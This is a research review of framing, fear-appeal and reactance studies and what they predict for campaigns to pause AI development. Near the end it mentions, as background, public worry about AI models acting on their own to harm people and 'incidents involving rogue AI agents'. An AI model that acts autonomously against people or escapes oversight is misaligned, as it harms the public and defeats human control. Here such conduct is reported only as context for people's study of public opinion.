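In an experiment on persuasive messages, everyone reads a case for the same action, unlike in the disease problem, where nobody recommends a programme. The researcher varies whether the case describes the benefits of acting or the losses from not acting, which psychologists call goal framing. To argue for safety tests, for example, the researcher could write that with tests, inspectors will catch dangerous AI systems before release, or that without tests, inspectors will miss them. The researcher then measures which version leaves more people in favour of tests.

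Early explanations of goal framing drew on loss aversion and predicted that describing losses could be more persuasive than describing gains. Kühberger reports that four meta-analyses from 2008 to 2020 found very small and mostly insignificant effects, and he doubts that goal framing works at all. Researchers often call a difference between groups very small when it is about a tenth of the standard deviation of people's answers. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, that would be about 4 percentage points.

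The average effect could be near zero because opposite effects cancel out. According to one later theory, people concerned with safety and obligations respond more to losses, while people concerned with achievement respond more to gains. If so, a loss frame would help with some audiences and hurt with others. Campaigners could use this only if they knew in advance which kind of audience they were addressing, and a slogan on national television reaches both.

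Research on the environment is somewhat more favourable to loss frames. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, cite a systematic review of 47 studies by Homar and Cvelbar, who found that describing environmental harm had more effect on what people reported about themselves, including their attitudes. A loss frame might therefore raise support in a survey without leading people to phone a legislator. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a review of more than 430 studies, in which attempts to change environmental behaviour typically increased it by 2 to 12 percentage points. Payments and comparisons with other people worked best, and education and feedback worked least well. Rewording a message therefore probably affects behaviour less than changing what people pay or showing them what others do.

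### What the research predicts about a pause

No experiment seems to have tested loss framing in messages about pausing AI development, so the predictions here are inferences from research on other choices.

Suppose that AI threatens 600,000 jobs. A pause would save 200,000 of them for certain, while continuing development would offer a one-in-three chance of saving all 600,000 and a two-in-three chance of losing them all. This is the disease problem with jobs in place of lives and larger numbers, and the formula gives the same preferences at any scale. People should lean towards the pause if a speaker describes the jobs it would save, and towards continuing if the speaker describes the 400,000 jobs that would disappear even with a pause. A campaigner for a pause who emphasized those losses could therefore increase support for continuing.

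Opponents of a pause can encourage the same risk-taking by describing the pause as a certain loss. They can say it will delay cures, reduce growth, or make the country give up its lead over rivals. Continuing development then looks like the only chance of avoiding a loss. Supporters can describe the pause as a sure way for people to keep what they have, such as their jobs and control over their institutions, in which case the theory predicts caution.

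Whether people see a pause as preventing a loss or causing one depends on their reference point. Someone who takes today's life as normal will see future cures as a gain and losing a job as a loss. Continuing AI development could bring both, so loss aversion matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked participants about an even chance of losing $100 or winning some larger amount, the typical participant wanted the prize to be about $202. If people judge AI the same way, they will want to continue only if its benefits are about twice as large as its equally likely harms. But someone who already counts on those cures, perhaps because a relative is ill, will see a delay as a loss and give it the extra weight.

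Both sides can claim that the other's policy would make people lose something, and prospect theory doesn't show which claim is right. When Brad Smith of Microsoft warned that China would race ahead, he treated America's lead as something the country already had. A supporter of a slowdown could treat human control over machines the same way, so the two sides would be arguing about the reference point, meaning what people count as already theirs, as much as about the facts.

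The likelihood of disaster also matters, because people tend to gamble when a loss is fairly likely and avoid gambling when it is unlikely. In the 1992 experiment, the typical participant treated a 95% chance of losing $100 as equal to losing $84 for certain, although the average loss was $95. But they treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equal to losing $8 for certain, although the average loss was $5. They would overpay to remove a small risk, as people often do when they buy insurance.

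If this carries over to AI, people who put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% may accept the certain losses from a pause more readily than its average benefit would justify. People who think catastrophe is likely may be more tempted to gamble on continuing development, contrary to what a campaigner would expect. Tversky and Kahneman add that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it, so the theory doesn't firmly predict how someone who puts the danger at one in ten thousand would respond. It also doesn't account for the fear that a catastrophe would arouse.

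People also value removing a risk more than reducing it, even when the benefit is the same. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study of a vaccine that would cut the chance of getting a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally likely viruses than when it was described as working half the time. By analogy, a ban that removes one danger, such as superintelligence, may sound better than a slowdown that makes several dangers somewhat less likely. The same preference may also have raised support for the mandatory standards in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, which were described as keeping AI under human control.

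These predictions all assume that the pause is the sure option, which many people doubt. If other countries kept training larger models, or if companies evaded the rules, a pause could slow growth without reducing the danger, and people would be choosing between two gambles. We can infer little about that choice from the disease problem. When a message describes a pause as a way to keep what people have, the pause's main advantage is its certainty. An opponent can remove that advantage by persuading people that a pause wouldn't hold, without mentioning gains or losses.

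When developers publish test results, they can report that a model passed 95% of its safety tests or that it failed 5%. This is attribute framing, which means describing a single feature in positive or negative terms, such as calling beef 80% lean or 20% fat. Kühberger considers the effect of such wording robust, but notes that it weakens or disappears once people have tried the product. The wording might therefore matter less to people who use a chatbot every day than to people who have only read about AI.

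### Experiments with messages about AI

Brodeur and colleagues ran the most informative experiment so far, with 2,142 US adults in 2025. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read that AI reduces energy use and speeds up the shift away from fossil fuels, while others read that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries. Half of each group were told the text came from a scientist, and half that it came from a journalist. A control group read nothing. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment, and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on scales from −100 to 100.

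| Difference from the control group, in points | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI is good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for regulating AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The negative text changed beliefs about the environment about five times as much as it changed support for regulation. Support was already fairly high in the control group, at about 42, and not everyone who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity concludes that the government should intervene. Whether the result for regulation is statistically significant also depends on the choice of test. Brodeur and colleagues tested only for a change in the direction they had predicted and got a p-value of 0.027. A test for a change in either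 direction would give about 0.054, just above the usual cut-off. It made almost no difference whether participants believed a scientist or a journalist had written the text.

Brodeur and colleagues call their texts gain-framed and loss-framed, but the texts emphasize different facts instead of describing the same fact as a gain or a loss. The claims that AI saves energy and that it uses a lot of electricity can both be true. The positive text was also mostly about making buildings more efficient, while the negative one was about AI in general. The researchers suggest this could be why the positive text did more to raise support for heating subsidies and the negative text did more to darken people's view of AI's effect on humanity. Because of these differences, the fact that beliefs fell by 29 points and rose by only 21 isn't evidence that losses count for more than gains.

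Other experiments have the same limitation. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older survey experiment with a nationally representative US sample, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including some of menacing robots from films, did not change their opinions. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (2026) reported two preregistered experiments in Germany. In one of them, 862 people read a news-style article about AI, and those who read about progress trusted AI more than those who read about risks. Both experiments show that the considerations a writer discusses affect readers' attitudes. A further limitation of the German experiment is that it measured trust in AI as a source of scientific information, not support for a law.

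A proper test of loss framing would change only the wording, not the facts or the recommendation. For example, one group could read that with a six-month pause, safety researchers will have time to finish their tests before the next model, and another group that without the pause, they will not. A second pair of messages, arguing against the pause, would show whether loss framing helps both sides. A study would need about 4,900 people for each pair of messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points between the two wordings.

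## Do warnings of extinction change minds?

Warnings that AI could kill everyone make people rate the danger higher, and in one randomised experiment they also raised support for a six-month pause. Researchers have mostly recorded what people said within minutes of reading, so we know much less about whether anyone acts on these warnings.

Psychologists call such warnings fear appeals. They describe a serious threat, usually along with something the audience can do about it. Fear appeals are also messages about losses, but they can persuade by telling people about a danger they hadn't considered, even if describing a familiar danger as a loss adds little. The weak results for loss framing don't rule this out, because both groups in those experiments learn about the same danger. In fear-appeal experiments, one group gets a stronger warning and the other gets a weaker one or none.

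### From threat to response

The extended parallel process model, which researchers still use in studies such as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, divides a person's reaction to a warning into two judgements. The person first judges how bad the outcome would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge whether the proposed response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

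People who think the recommended response is effective and feasible tend to address the danger by following it. People who are frightened but see no workable response tend to manage their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or playing down the threat. As early as 1953, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described audiences who stopped paying attention to frightening messages, became hostile to the speaker, or later forgot what they had heard.

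A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can throw away the cigarettes, but someone who reads that AI could end humanity can't stop a training run. They can easily phone a legislator, but they may doubt that the call would lead to a pause, that China would join it, or that a six-month pause would make AI any safer. An extinction warning therefore describes the most severe threat possible, while the available response is one that many people think won't work. According to the model, this is when people are most likely to manage their fear and ignore the danger.

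### What the health experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Averaged over attitudes, intentions and behaviour, people who saw a fear appeal were 0.29 standard deviations closer to its recommendation than people who saw a milder message or none. That would be about 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly. Warnings worked better when they described both a severe outcome and a high personal risk, and when they asked people to act once rather than repeatedly.

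Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested whether a warning backfires, or only works less well, when it doesn't assure people that they can do something effective. The data supported only the second claim, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones, but the evidence that they did better was mixed.

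*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) used 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants to examine which kind of efficacy matters. The average effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.31 standard deviations.

| What the warning included | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the recommended action works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
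| A statement that the audience can carry it out | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Messages that told people the remedy works had about twice the effect of those that didn't, while telling people they could carry it out made no measurable difference. These comparisons are mostly between separate experiments that also differed in other ways, so the statement that the remedy works may not explain all of the first difference. Only one experiment in the data varied the two statements independently.

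These averages may not apply to AI policy. About 80% of the messages concerned health, and nearly half the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. The effect was 0.55 for cancer but 0.06 for environmental and social issues, the category closest to AI policy. An effect of 0.06 would shift opinion on an evenly divided question by about 2 percentage points. This estimate comes from only 11 comparisons, but it's a reason to expect an extinction warning to have a smaller effect than a typical health warning.

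Even for health warnings, there is much less evidence about behaviour than about opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that warnings affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

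Psychologists still disagree about whether to use fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and colleagues concluded that such appeals work only in very rare cases, and several other groups replied. The sceptics' evidence includes an earlier meta-analysis by Peters and colleagues, cited by Bigsby and Albarracín, which found no significant effect on behaviour (0.11 standard deviations). With only eight comparisons, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

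### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

Terror management theory gives another reason why extinction warnings might backfire. As *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* explains, the theory holds that people manage their terror of death by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation, and by feeling that they are valued members of it. While they are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away or deny that they are at risk. Once the thought fades from attention, they defend their group's values more strongly. If this is right, a reader might dismiss an extinction warning at first and later become more patriotic, and perhaps more determined that America should beat China to advanced AI.

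In the standard experiment, one group writes about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them as they die. A comparison group writes about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. After a few minutes of distraction, everyone reads an essay criticising the United States and then rates its author. The theory predicts that the people who wrote about death will give the author lower ratings.

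The evidence that reminders of death change people's responses once looked strong, but it has weakened. Burke and colleagues' meta-analysis of 277 experiments found an average correlation of 0.35 between the two. A later meta-analysis by Schindler and colleagues found about 0.17, and the effect on people's defence of their worldview wasn't robust after allowing for publication bias and other weaknesses in the research. *Not so terrifying after all* (2023) reports both figures along with five experiments by Treger, Benau and Timko, none of which reproduced the basic effect. The combined effect across the five experiments did not differ significantly from zero.

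In one of the five, 55 of the 203 participants wrote about their own death and 47 wrote about a sudden end to all human life, a topic particularly relevant to AI. Those who wrote about their own death gave the critical author an average of 3.55 out of 7, and everyone else gave 3.56. The people who wrote about the end of humanity didn't differ significantly from those who wrote about dental pain either. But each of these two groups had fewer than 50 people, so the study could have missed a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

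Treger and colleagues meant to extend the theory rather than test it. They didn't preregister the experiments, and they don't conclude that the theory is false. But other researchers have also failed to find effects the theory predicts. In *Are we truly special and unique*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) used 128 volunteers to try to replicate a finding that reminders of death make people prefer an essay describing humans as distinct from animals. They found no such effect.

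The theory also did badly when Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of its predictions on fear appeals, 89 of which mentioned death. The data supported none of the three, including the prediction that mentioning death weakens a warning if it asks people to give up something that supports their self-esteem. So there is little evidence that a warning fails merely because it mentions death. But these studies mostly concerned a person's own death, and people may think differently about a disaster in which everyone dies.

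### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

An early experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford tested fear appeals about AI. The researcher randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or, as a control, none of them. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or people lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

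| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk of extinction | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed, then the hopeful |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three; highest average after the hopeful article, but no significant difference among the three |
| Support for a six-month pause | Raised most by the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Slightly higher after the fearful and hopeful articles |

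The fearful article changed answers most visibly at the ends of the seven-point risk scale. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk of extinction extremely low. Only 9% of them called it extremely high, but that compares with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people per group, the margin of error on this difference of 7 percentage points is roughly 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

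Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which probably offset some of the effect of the fear. That resembles the rejection that the extended parallel process model predicts, but the article still raised perceived risk on average.

The results on regulation also fit the model. Readers of the hopeful article were more confident that regulation would work, and this confidence and the article's greater credibility explained at least part of their support. Fear increased support for regulation too. Frightened readers were also more likely to support the pause, but hopeful readers were less likely to, perhaps because people who have just read about promising safety work see less need to stop. If so, an article that persuades people the problem is solvable might help a campaign for mandatory standards but hurt one for a pause.

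We should be cautious about explanations based on emotions because the researcher randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings, which participants reported themselves. People who frighten easily may also tend to favour pauses, in which case fear would predict support without causing it.

The study also used only one article for each emotion. The articles could have differed in clarity or examples, and a second pair might have given a different result. The researcher acknowledges testing too many outcomes without firm hypotheses, so some of the significant results may be due to chance.

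The experiment was also too small to rank the articles on regulation. With 300 people per group, the margin of error on a difference between two articles is about 0.16 standard deviations. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, stating that the remedy works was associated with an increase of 0.17 standard deviations. If the hopeful article had an advantage of that size, the experiment would fail to detect it nearly half the time.

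### The news items of 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce threats to human survival, ran two studies in early 2023. In the first, 500 American and Dutch participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, then estimated again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and rose more after videos than after articles.

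The group also reports that 40% of participants became more aware of the danger, meaning that they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time. But the group counted only these increases and ignored decreases. Even if people had answered at random, some would have moved AI up the list and others down, so the 40% doesn't measure the effect of the news items.

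The Existential Risk Observatory ran the second study in April, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and asked Americans about that pause. It used news items from several outlets and about 50 participants in each survey. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe".

| Question | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI labs pause training for at least six months? | 24% | 39% |
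| If they don't do so quickly, should the government impose a moratorium? | 22% | 35% |

Results differed greatly between items. After the CNN and CNBC items, 54% said yes to a pause by the labs. Support generally increased, except in the Fox News surveys. Participants also rated how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause, from 0 to 10. The average rose by 1.5 points after the CNN item and after a Time essay that called for shutting AI down, but by only 0.1 and 0.3 after two Fox News items.

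These figures don't show that CNN is more persuasive than Fox, because the outlets differed in whether their items recommended a pause, as well as in their audiences and reputations. On CNN, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why AI experiments must be paused, and the CNBC item argued for a six-month pause. One Fox item reported an AI pioneer's remark that AI might conceivably wipe out humanity, and the other covered the White House's response to concerns about AI. The surveys were also small, with 50 people each, so the margin of error on any single percentage is about 14 points.

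Both studies were before-and-after surveys without a control group, so they may overstate the effect of the news items. The participants came from Prolific, a paid survey website, and the researchers apparently didn't weight the answers to match the public. One commenter on the studies pointed out that 74% of Prolific's users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a much longer message. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI threatens human survival. Greg Kestin, a physics educator at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward.

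About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose most among people who said they had known little about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
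|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about the subject before. Overall, 54 of the 89 participants gave the same answer both times. The survey offered seven ranges of probability, some of them 20 points wide, so people could have changed their estimates slightly without changing their answer. The decline among experts comes from two people.

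These attendees had chosen to go to an evening talk about a book whose title predicts everyone's death. Their typical estimate before the talk was around 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. We can't say whether the talk would move the public more or less. Attendees may have been unusually open to the argument, but 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise (it reached 96%).

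Without a control group, we also can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the occasion. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares could have partly addressed this by randomly assigning half the audience to answer only before the talk and half only after it, though this would have required many more people. A comparison with a lecture on another subject would also have helped.

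It is plausible that newcomers to the topic changed their minds more, because more of the talk was new to them. But participants rated their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind might have concluded that they had known little before, which would produce the same pattern. The matched results also omit about half the audience, including 40 people who completed only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second survey, the reported average change is too high.

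### When people report their own change

In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 100 Americans spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and about as many said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that outreach can readily change the public's views, but these self-reports can't establish that.

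Wilson questioned participants only after they had read the text, asking how it had affected them. To answer accurately, they had to remember how worried they had been three minutes earlier and compare that with how worried they were now. Many people probably answer an easier question, such as whether the text was alarming or whether they are worried about AI. Someone who was already very worried might say "more concerned" to show agreement. Participants may also have said it to be polite, especially the 20 who were Wilson's friends and relatives.

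At Harvard, people answered the same question before and after an hour of talk and discussion, and 33% gave a higher estimate the second time. The audiences and questions were too different for an exact comparison, but it's hard to believe that a three-minute text changed more than twice as many minds. A control group that read about something unrelated and then answered Wilson's questions would show how many people say they have become more concerned without reading a warning.

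Wilson assigned the texts at random, so comparing them is fair. A story about humans gradually losing control did best, and an explanation of how AI systems can pursue their goals too literally did worst. But with about 25 readers for each text, the differences weren't statistically significant.

### Fear and the choice of policy

The Oxford experiment is the best of these studies for judging whether a warning increases support for a pause, because it had a control group. But the researcher asked about the pause and the regulator separately, and people can support both. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, voters preferred standards to a temporary ban by three to one when they had to choose. An extinction warning might make some of them prefer the ban or want stricter standards, and the Oxford results don't show which.

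The effect of a warning may also have changed since the early studies, when readers were often hearing the argument for the first time. In September 2026, most Americans told CBS News that they worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. If the Harvard pattern holds more widely, a warning will have less effect on people who already know the argument. But they may also find it more credible after a year of incidents involving rogue AI agents, which would increase its effect.

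No experiment seems to have given everyone the same extinction warning and varied only what they were told about whether a pause would work. One group could read that inspectors can detect large training runs, for instance, and another that they can't. The health research suggests that the first group would be more willing to act. But doctors can cite trials in which a vaccine worked. Nobody has yet tried an international pause on AI, so campaigners would have no comparable proof that one would work.

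## When does a call to stop provoke resistance?

A campaign that demands a stop could turn some of its audience against it, because people dislike being told what to do. In health research, commanding language makes readers angrier, but the anger seems to reduce their agreement with the message only slightly. A pause in AI training would also not restrict most people's own choices, so those who resist the idea are more likely to be reacting to the policy or the person proposing it than to a sense of lost freedom.

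### How reactance works

Reactance is the anger and counter-arguing that arise when people feel someone is taking a freedom from them. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) explains that Brehm's "freedoms" are beliefs about how one may act, feel or think. People have such a freedom only if they know about it and think they can use it. Anything that makes the freedom harder to use is a threat, and reactance should be stronger when the freedom matters more.

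Reactance motivates people to restore a threatened freedom. A student who reads a warning against binge drinking might go out and drink. The student might also restore the freedom indirectly, by liking drinking more, criticizing whoever wrote the warning, or denying that binge drinking is a problem. Someone who reads that AI companies must stop can't defy the message by starting a training run, so any reactance would have to take one of these indirect forms.

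For decades, researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects. Brehm himself co-wrote in 1981 that nobody could measure it directly. This made the theory hard to test, because researchers could blame reactance whenever a message failed.

In 2005, Dillard and Shen varied how strongly messages about flossing and student drinking threatened readers' freedom. They compared four accounts of reactance: anger alone, counter-arguing alone, the two as separate reactions, and the two as inseparable parts of one reaction. The last account fitted the data best, and Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies and 4,942 people also supported it.

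In their method, participants rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, and write down what they thought while reading. Research assistants then count the negative thoughts. Many later studies replace this slow step with ratings. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, asked whether people's thoughts had been mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. Because a message can also annoy readers for other reasons, such as bad grammar, researchers use separate questions to measure the threat to freedom, for example whether the message "tried to make a decision for me".

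### What commanding language costs

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies, published between 2005 and 2024, in which some people read more commanding messages than others.

| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Commanding language and anger | 0.21 |
| Commanding language and negative thoughts | 0.17 |
| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 |

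The first correlation means that commanding language raised anger by about 0.4 standard deviations. To estimate how much agreement this costs, we can multiply the two correlations for anger:

0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05.

That is a loss of about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 4 percentage points on a question that divides the public evenly. Adding the figure for negative thoughts would count much of the same reaction twice. Even 4 points may be too high, since some people are angry at a message because they already disagree with it. The analysis also found no difference in reactance between gain and loss frames, so reactance probably doesn't explain why loss frames persuade so little.

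*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions from 35 studies with 10,658 participants. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but relatively weak, and that results varied widely between experiments. Commanding messages used words such as "must" and "have to", while gentler ones used "could" and "consider". Adding more commanding features didn't predict a stronger sense of threat.

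All 35 studies concerned personal health, where readers have to change their own behavior. Readers of a message about AI policy are asked to support a restriction on somebody else, so the effect could well be smaller.

### How often messages backfire

A message backfires when people who see it end up further from its position than people who don't. Most reactance experiments can't show this, because they compare two messages without including a group that reads neither. Suppose 50% of people support a pause without reading anything, 56% after a gentle appeal and 52% after a commanding one. The commanding appeal is less effective than the gentle one, but it still raises support by two points.

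Reynolds-Tylus notes that health campaigns sometimes produce the opposite of what they recommend. But large studies that compare a message with a milder one, or with no message, seldom find this effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of it for fear appeals.

A campaign can gain support overall while provoking resistance among the people most opposed to it. Rode and colleagues (2022) describe evidence that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change substantially raises their estimate of that consensus but changes their other attitudes less. They also cite a 2019 study by Ma and colleagues that found reactance among climate sceptics.

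The closest evidence on AI suggests that calls to stop do not generally backfire. In two experiments from *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Americans who learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. In one control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats already supported a stop, so Republicans were not more opposed than Democrats at the outset. But the participants learned about a problem, and they might have reacted differently to a campaigner who demanded their support.

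### What reduces the anger

Gentler wording is the best-supported way to reduce resistance, although it can make a recommendation less clear. Researchers have also tried to keep the request clear and soften people's reaction to it.

One way to reduce resistance is to end a message by reminding people that the choice is theirs. This made college students feel less threatened by a message about exercise. In a study about recycling, it helped only when the message was commanding. It made no difference in radio advertisements for organ donation, possibly because the reminder was very short.

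Offering a real choice has reduced resistance in the few studies that tried it. Students who could choose between sunscreen and protective clothing felt less threatened than those who heard only about sunscreen. Stories have also helped. Stories about managing diabetes produced less anger and fewer counter-arguments than plain educational text, and readers liked the advice more.

Giving reasons also seems to reduce resistance. *Don't touch that dial* studied how people respond when a smart thermostat changes its setting. Anger averaged 1.49 among people who received an explanation and 1.77 among those who didn't, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Negative thoughts were also lower with an explanation, by about 0.4.

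*Polite But Boring?* (2026) found that people felt less anger and less threat to their freedom when a chatbot gave feedback politely, but they also described being bored and disengaged. That is a drawback outside an experiment, where people can scroll past a dull message.

A pause campaign can use only some of these remedies. It can't tell companies that a binding law is optional, but it can tell readers they are free to make up their own minds, let supporters choose between signing a petition and phoning a legislator, and explain why it wants the pause.

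### Whose freedom would a pause threaten?

No study seems to have measured reactance to restrictions on AI development. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine what predicts support for slowing AI and banning some kinds of it. The predictors were trust in institutions, trust in AI and perceived risk; a sense of threatened freedom was not among them. The predictions in this table are therefore inferences from the theory.

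| Audience | What a training pause takes from them | Predicted reactance |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads and investors | Plans, revenue, perhaps a lead over rivals | Strong |
| Researchers who train frontier models | Work they are free to do now | Strong, but weaker if they help design the pause |
| People waiting for a cure or a better product | Something they expect but don't yet have | Moderate if they feel entitled to it |
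| People who use today's chatbots | Nothing at first | Weak |
| Opponents of government regulation | No freedom of their own | Weak, though they may still dislike the policy |

Hardly anyone believes they are free to train a frontier model, so a pause would take away a freedom that few people think they have. Evidence from climate policy suggests that people accept limits more readily when those limits don't threaten their own habits. According to *When Visual Communication Backfires*, 81% of Swiss residents said they would pay more for local and seasonal products, but only 40% were willing to give up their car.

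A policy is more likely to provoke resistance if it removes tools that people already use. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the backlash from ChatGPT users, who protested the loss of the GPT-4o model under the hashtag #Keep4o. A training pause would leave such models running, but a law that also withdrew existing models would give millions of people a reason to oppose it.

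Opponents can also present a restriction on companies as a threat to everyone. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* cites the commentator Dean Ball's argument that a US-only pause would have unacceptable consequences for Americans' rights and liberties. Supporters can respond that a few companies are deciding everyone's future without asking. If readers accept that, reactance would favour a pause.

The wording of an appeal can threaten people's freedom even when the policy it proposes doesn't. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* notes that people value the freedom to hold an opinion, to change it, and to avoid taking a position at all. "You must support a pause" threatens these freedoms in a way that "companies should pause" doesn't.

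### Three things that look like reactance

People who feel no loss of freedom may still reject a call to pause because of solution aversion, which is doubting a problem because one dislikes its remedy. Campbell and Kay tested this in *Solution Aversion* (2014) on Republicans' scepticism about climate science. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then evaluated a policy response. Among Republicans, 22% believed in a rise at least that large when the response was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' belief didn't depend on the remedy.

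Similarly, liberals who favoured gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If the climate experiment was the largest and half its participants were Republicans, split equally between the two remedies, the margin of error on the 33-point gap would be almost 20 points. The effect was probably real in that sample, but it could have been much smaller or larger. Direct replications are hard to find. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science* quotes the journalist Chris Mooney cautioning that praising clean energy as a free-market solution might not reduce the political divide.

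Solution aversion would matter for AI because campaigners usually present the danger and the pause together. Someone who hates regulation could then doubt a danger they might have accepted from a speaker who proposed better engineering. Solution aversion would also fit the 2026 dial tests, in which conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", though that preference has other possible explanations.

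Another listener may accept the danger but disagree with the policy. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* grants that AI carries "immense risks", but argues that the safety movement's proposals can't meaningfully reduce them. Evidence that a pause could work might answer that objection, but softer wording wouldn't.

A third listener may distrust the speaker. When the head of an AI company calls for a slowdown, people may suspect a plan to hold back competitors. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* lists attacking the source among the effects of reactance, so researchers can easily confuse distrust with reactance. If people trust a speaker less after a message, we can't tell whether distrust caused their resistance or resulted from it.

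To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to vary the remedy, the wording and the speaker independently. *Controversy matters* did part of this by varying the remedy in newspaper articles attributed to a scientist. Some readers saw only information about a danger. Others also saw a proposal, either for laws to warn the public or for regulation and mandated solutions.

An AI version could give all participants the same description of the danger, then randomly vary the remedy (none, safety research or a training pause), the tone (commanding or gentle) and the speaker (a company head or an independent scientist).

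| Explanation | What the researcher would see |
|---|---|
| Reactance | A commanding tone makes people feel more threatened and angry, and lowers support for the same policy |
| Solution aversion | People believe less in the danger when the remedy is a pause |
| Plain disagreement | People reject the pause, but believe in the danger as much as before and feel little anger |
| Distrust | Support depends on who is speaking, whatever the remedy and tone |

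If about 400 people read each of the design's twelve versions, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect of tone across all versions. The study would be too small to show whether tone matters more when a company head is speaking.

### "Stop now" and "not until"

Campaigners can demand that companies stop training now, or that they build nothing more powerful until they can show they can control it. The second demand sounds less like a command, and it includes a reason and a way for companies to regain their freedom. Reactance theory therefore predicts that it will provoke less anger, especially among people who work for the companies.

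Researchers don't seem to have compared these two wordings in a randomised experiment. The health studies changed only the tone of a recommendation, but "not until" can also change the policy. A company that has already shown control could continue under the conditional demand but would have to stop under the unconditional one.
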